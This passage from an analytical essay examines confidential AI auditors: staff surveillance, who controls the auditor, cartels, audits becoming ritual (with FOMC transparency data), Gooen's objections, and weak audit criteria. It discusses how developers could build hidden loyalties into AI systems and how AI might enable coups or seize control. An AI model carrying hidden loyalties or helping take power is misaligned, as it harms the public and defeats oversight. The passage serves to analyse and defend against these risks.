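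The usual proposals for protecting staff limit what an employer may collect and ask. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) recommends telling employees about surveillance, collecting only the data that documentable risks require, and defining the legal limits clearly. In Forethought's design for a confidential auditor, the parties fix the questions in advance and the operator deletes the data afterwards. An auditor set up to check a claim about training could not then tell the employer who spoke to a journalist. Employees would be safer still if their representatives had to approve any new question.

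These limits are a good safeguard against managers misusing the auditor, but managers can still search the same messages with another program. An audit could make this easier, because an auditor that needs complete records encourages a company to record more. In April 2026, Meta began monitoring employees' laptops. Its technology chief had promised to control the data tightly, but in June, IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* reported that private conversations, transcripts and performance data had been open to anyone at the company. Meta suspended the programme, said it had no sign of improper access, and planned to resume it. Records that a company creates only for an audit should therefore go straight into sealed storage that its managers can't search.

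### Control over the auditor

If several critical organisations used the same auditor, whoever controlled it could learn their secrets or choose what it overlooked. Strict limits on the auditor's output, such as allowing only "yes" or "no", reduce the risk of leaked secrets, but they don't stop whoever controls the auditor from making it answer "no" when there is a problem.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the most extreme form of such power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems more capable than the best human experts could remove this check. A leader could replace people with systems that obey only the leader, developers could build hidden loyalties into the systems, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them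 to plan a takeover or design weapons. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those that existed when the paper was published.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Their refusal probably prevented something worse. An AI overseer that read every senior officer's messages could have removed this check by telling the president beforehand which commanders were likely to refuse. It could also have ignored the president's own preparations.

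An honest auditor would make a coup harder, because the organisers need secrecy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. An auditor could protect a country or endanger it, depending largely on who controls it, and their main remedy is to spread that control. They recommend sharing information about powerful AI systems with employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI projects, since robots from two makers that used the same model would share any loyalty hidden in that model.

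The same approach could work for auditors. Suppose three suppliers' systems read the same records, and each has a 10% chance of secretly serving the same leader. If a majority must agree before anyone investigates, the leader needs to control at least two systems, which has a 2.8% chance. If one alarm is enough to start an investigation, the leader needs all three, which has a 0.1% chance. This rule would produce up to three times as many false alarms as a single system, but a panel drawn from rival parties could check them. The figures assume that the suppliers are independent, which they would not be if one government department could threaten to cancel its contracts with all three.

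*Policy ideas* proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of governments' own use of AI, and that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. AI developers are badly placed to do this checking because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. AI systems are easier to supervise than human officials in one respect, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other systems can read.

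Spreading control gives more people access to secrets that they might leak. A determined leader could also abolish many of the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but answer that one person can't remove all the safeguards alone, and that leaders may not consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. This answer is reasonable as long as several developers have systems of similar ability. If one project were far ahead, as Forethought points out, outsiders might be unable to detect a hidden loyalty in its systems, and adding weaker auditors would give little protection.

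### Honest deals and cartels

Confidential auditing helps organisations keep agreements they could not otherwise check, including agreements that harm everyone else. Forethought gives price-setting, crime rings and coup plots as examples, and worries that AI companies could collude against the rest of society.

A working AI auditor could help a price-fixing cartel last. Suppose two cement makers secretly agree to keep prices high, which earns each an extra £5 million a year. Either can earn another £4 million a year by quietly undercutting the other, until the other notices and the cartel collapses. If that takes three years, the cheat gains £12 million before losing the £5 million a year. If an AI auditor reads both firms' invoices every month, the cheat gains only about £330,000 before the same loss. Neither firm has a reason to cheat, so the cartel lasts. If the auditor deletes the invoices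 afterwards, the competition authority also has less evidence to find.

An agreement between AI developers to delay dangerous models has much the same structure as a conspiracy against customers, because in both cases competitors agree to hold back a product and check that everyone complies. The technology can't distinguish between the two, so somebody has to judge the agreement's purpose.

Forethought still favours carefully chosen versions of such tools. It argues that better coordination could have very large benefits, might be close to necessary for developing advanced AI safely, and would help the rest of society organise against cartels and plots. This is a strong argument for letting developers verify one another's safety commitments, but it doesn't support a general service that monitors any agreement its customers choose.

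Forethought also expects people to build these tools anyway, with less thought for the dangers if cautious groups stay out. That argument is weaker for confidential auditors than for most of the other tools it discusses. Forethought says that confidential monitoring may need large investments and that commercial incentives alone may not produce it, so cautious funders could influence whether and when it is built. Forethought's examples of tools with little potential for misuse are open ones, such as software that helps a group discuss a decision in public. It calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question.

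The safest version would probably keep the data secret but publish the questions the auditor answers. Two AI developers would lose little by announcing that an auditor checks whether either has trained a model above an agreed size. Two cement makers could hardly announce that it checks whether either has cut its prices, because that would reveal a cartel. A publication rule wouldn't stop every abuse, since a cartel could buy its own secure machine and run an open-weight model on it. But if honest agreements were normally public, investigators would have good reason to look into a secret one.

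### Audit as ritual

An organisation may respond to an accurate auditor by improving its records instead of its conduct. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals, in which organisations reshape themselves to be easy to inspect and the inspections reassure people more than they inform them. According to a summary of Power's research published by REF, the British system for assessing university research, value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked but tended to check measurable outputs and costs. Power also warned in The Independent that the spread of audits was giving inspectors more power at the expense of the people whose work they inspect.

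AI makes the ritual easier to perform. If an auditor checks that managers have recorded their reasons for every major decision, managers can have a language model write five plausible pages in a minute, whether or not anybody considered those reasons. Power's later *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) is less pessimistic, concluding that auditing doesn't inherently damage the work it examines and may add value.

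People can also keep their real discussions out of the records. Good evidence about this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its members believed their discussions were private until 1993, when they learned staff had been keeping transcripts. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish all transcripts after five years. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compared 32 meetings before the change with 32 after. The committee includes governors, who work together in Washington, and presidents of regional banks, who don't attend the governors' earlier discussions.

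| Dissent from the chairman's proposal | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Bank presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors, in the vote | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Bank presidents, in the vote | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Dissent fell most among the members who could settle their differences beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, wrote that the governors had a serious exchange of ideas on the Monday before a meeting and that members gave prepared statements the next day. He arrived after the change, so he couldn't compare this with earlier practice. Dissent could also have fallen because decisions had become easier, but Swank and colleagues found no sign of that. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, also found that members became less likely to disagree with the chairman.

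The best reply comes from a study of the same committee, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), which used software to analyse what members talked about. Meetings became more scripted, and newer members, who had more to gain from a good reputation, expressed less dissent when the committee discussed what to do. But when it discussed the state of the economy, the same members used more figures and covered more topics, which suggests better preparation. Their choice of topics also influenced colleagues more. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. The transcripts don't record what people said elsewhere, so they don't rule out a move to private meetings.

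A confidential auditor should have a weaker effect on ordinary disagreement, because it publishes a short finding instead of the whole debate. But it gives people who are breaking a rule a stronger reason to talk off the record. The auditor can look for the gaps this leaves in the record. If a board approved 12 risky projects in two-minute meetings and no one asked a question in writing, the real discussion either happened elsewhere or never happened. The files can't show which, so a person would have to interview the directors.

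### Gooen's three objections

Gooen, whose essay makes the case for AI inspectors, also discusses three ways in which they could backfire.

One concern is that using AI to help govern powerful organisations could make it easier for AI systems to seize control. Gooen replies that systems differ enormously in ability, and that a heavily restricted one could read messages and report misconduct without having any executive power. Organisations could also require both a person and an AI system to approve sensitive actions, so that neither could act alone. Gooen adds that truly dangerous systems might gain power regardless of where people first used them.

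This reply is convincing for an auditor that only reports, but less so for an overseer that can halt projects. The restrictions may also be hard to maintain, since finding a fault in a developer's training code takes a capable model. Gooen's last point is weak, because the existence of other routes to power is no reason to create another.

Gooen also considers whether AI would make governance too complex for anyone to understand, and answers that organisations would have to invest in understanding these systems, but that well-designed ones could be more consistent than individual leaders, whose biases often go unchecked. Gooen compares them to units of measurement and building codes, which made other important systems more reliable. This comparison is too generous to AI, because a building code is a public document that stays the same until somebody amends it, while a new version of a language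 model can judge the same files very differently. Fixing the version and publishing the criteria would make an AI auditor more like a building code, but a permanent overseer with wide discretion would still be hard to predict.

The last objection is that people would trust the tools too much and become less vigilant. Gooen accepts this danger, proposes communicating the tools' limits clearly, and calls the balance of benefit and harm an empirical question. This is the weakest of Gooen's replies. In experiments, people have followed an automated aid even when the instruments in front of them showed it was wrong. A highly accurate auditor could make the problem worse, because its users would almost never see it fail.

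People may also lose the skill to check the AI auditor. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. Human auditors could lose skill in the same way, since junior staff learn to recognise a suspicious contract by reading thousands of ordinary ones. An audit firm could protect this skill by having people examine some files, perhaps 100 out of every 2,000, without seeing the AI's conclusions. Comparing their conclusions with the AI's would also test the AI.

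### A flawless auditor with the developer's criteria

Suppose an AI developer engages an auditor that reads every record, never makes a mistake, favours nobody and leaks nothing, and the developer writes the criteria. One criterion is that every model must have a safety review before release, where a review is any meeting of two employees that lasts at least ten minutes. The developer releases 20 models in a year, each after such a meeting, but in six of the meetings the employees discuss only the launch date. The auditor correctly reports that the developer complied every time.

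The people who would bear the risk might instead write a criterion that requires reviewers to read the test results and answer every objection in writing. Under that criterion, an auditor that misses 30% of violations would find about four of the six bad reviews. The flawless auditor using the developer's definition would find none, even if it were more intelligent or had more access.

A flawless auditor's report could do more harm than no report if the criteria it applies are weak. An investor who knew nothing about a company's safety reviews might ask what happened in them, but one who reads that the auditor found full compliance probably won't. Publishing the criteria helps, because critics can then object if a ten-minute chat counts as a safety review. This matters for the companies that signed the White House accord, because they are to set minimum internal standards for their own controls.

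The auditor could also help by reporting what the criteria leave out. It has read the notes of all 20 meetings, so it could point out that six of the meetings never mentioned safety, but only if the agreement allows comments as well as a "yes" or "no". It would also need a standard for deciding which omissions are serious enough to mention, and someone other than the developer would have to write that standard.
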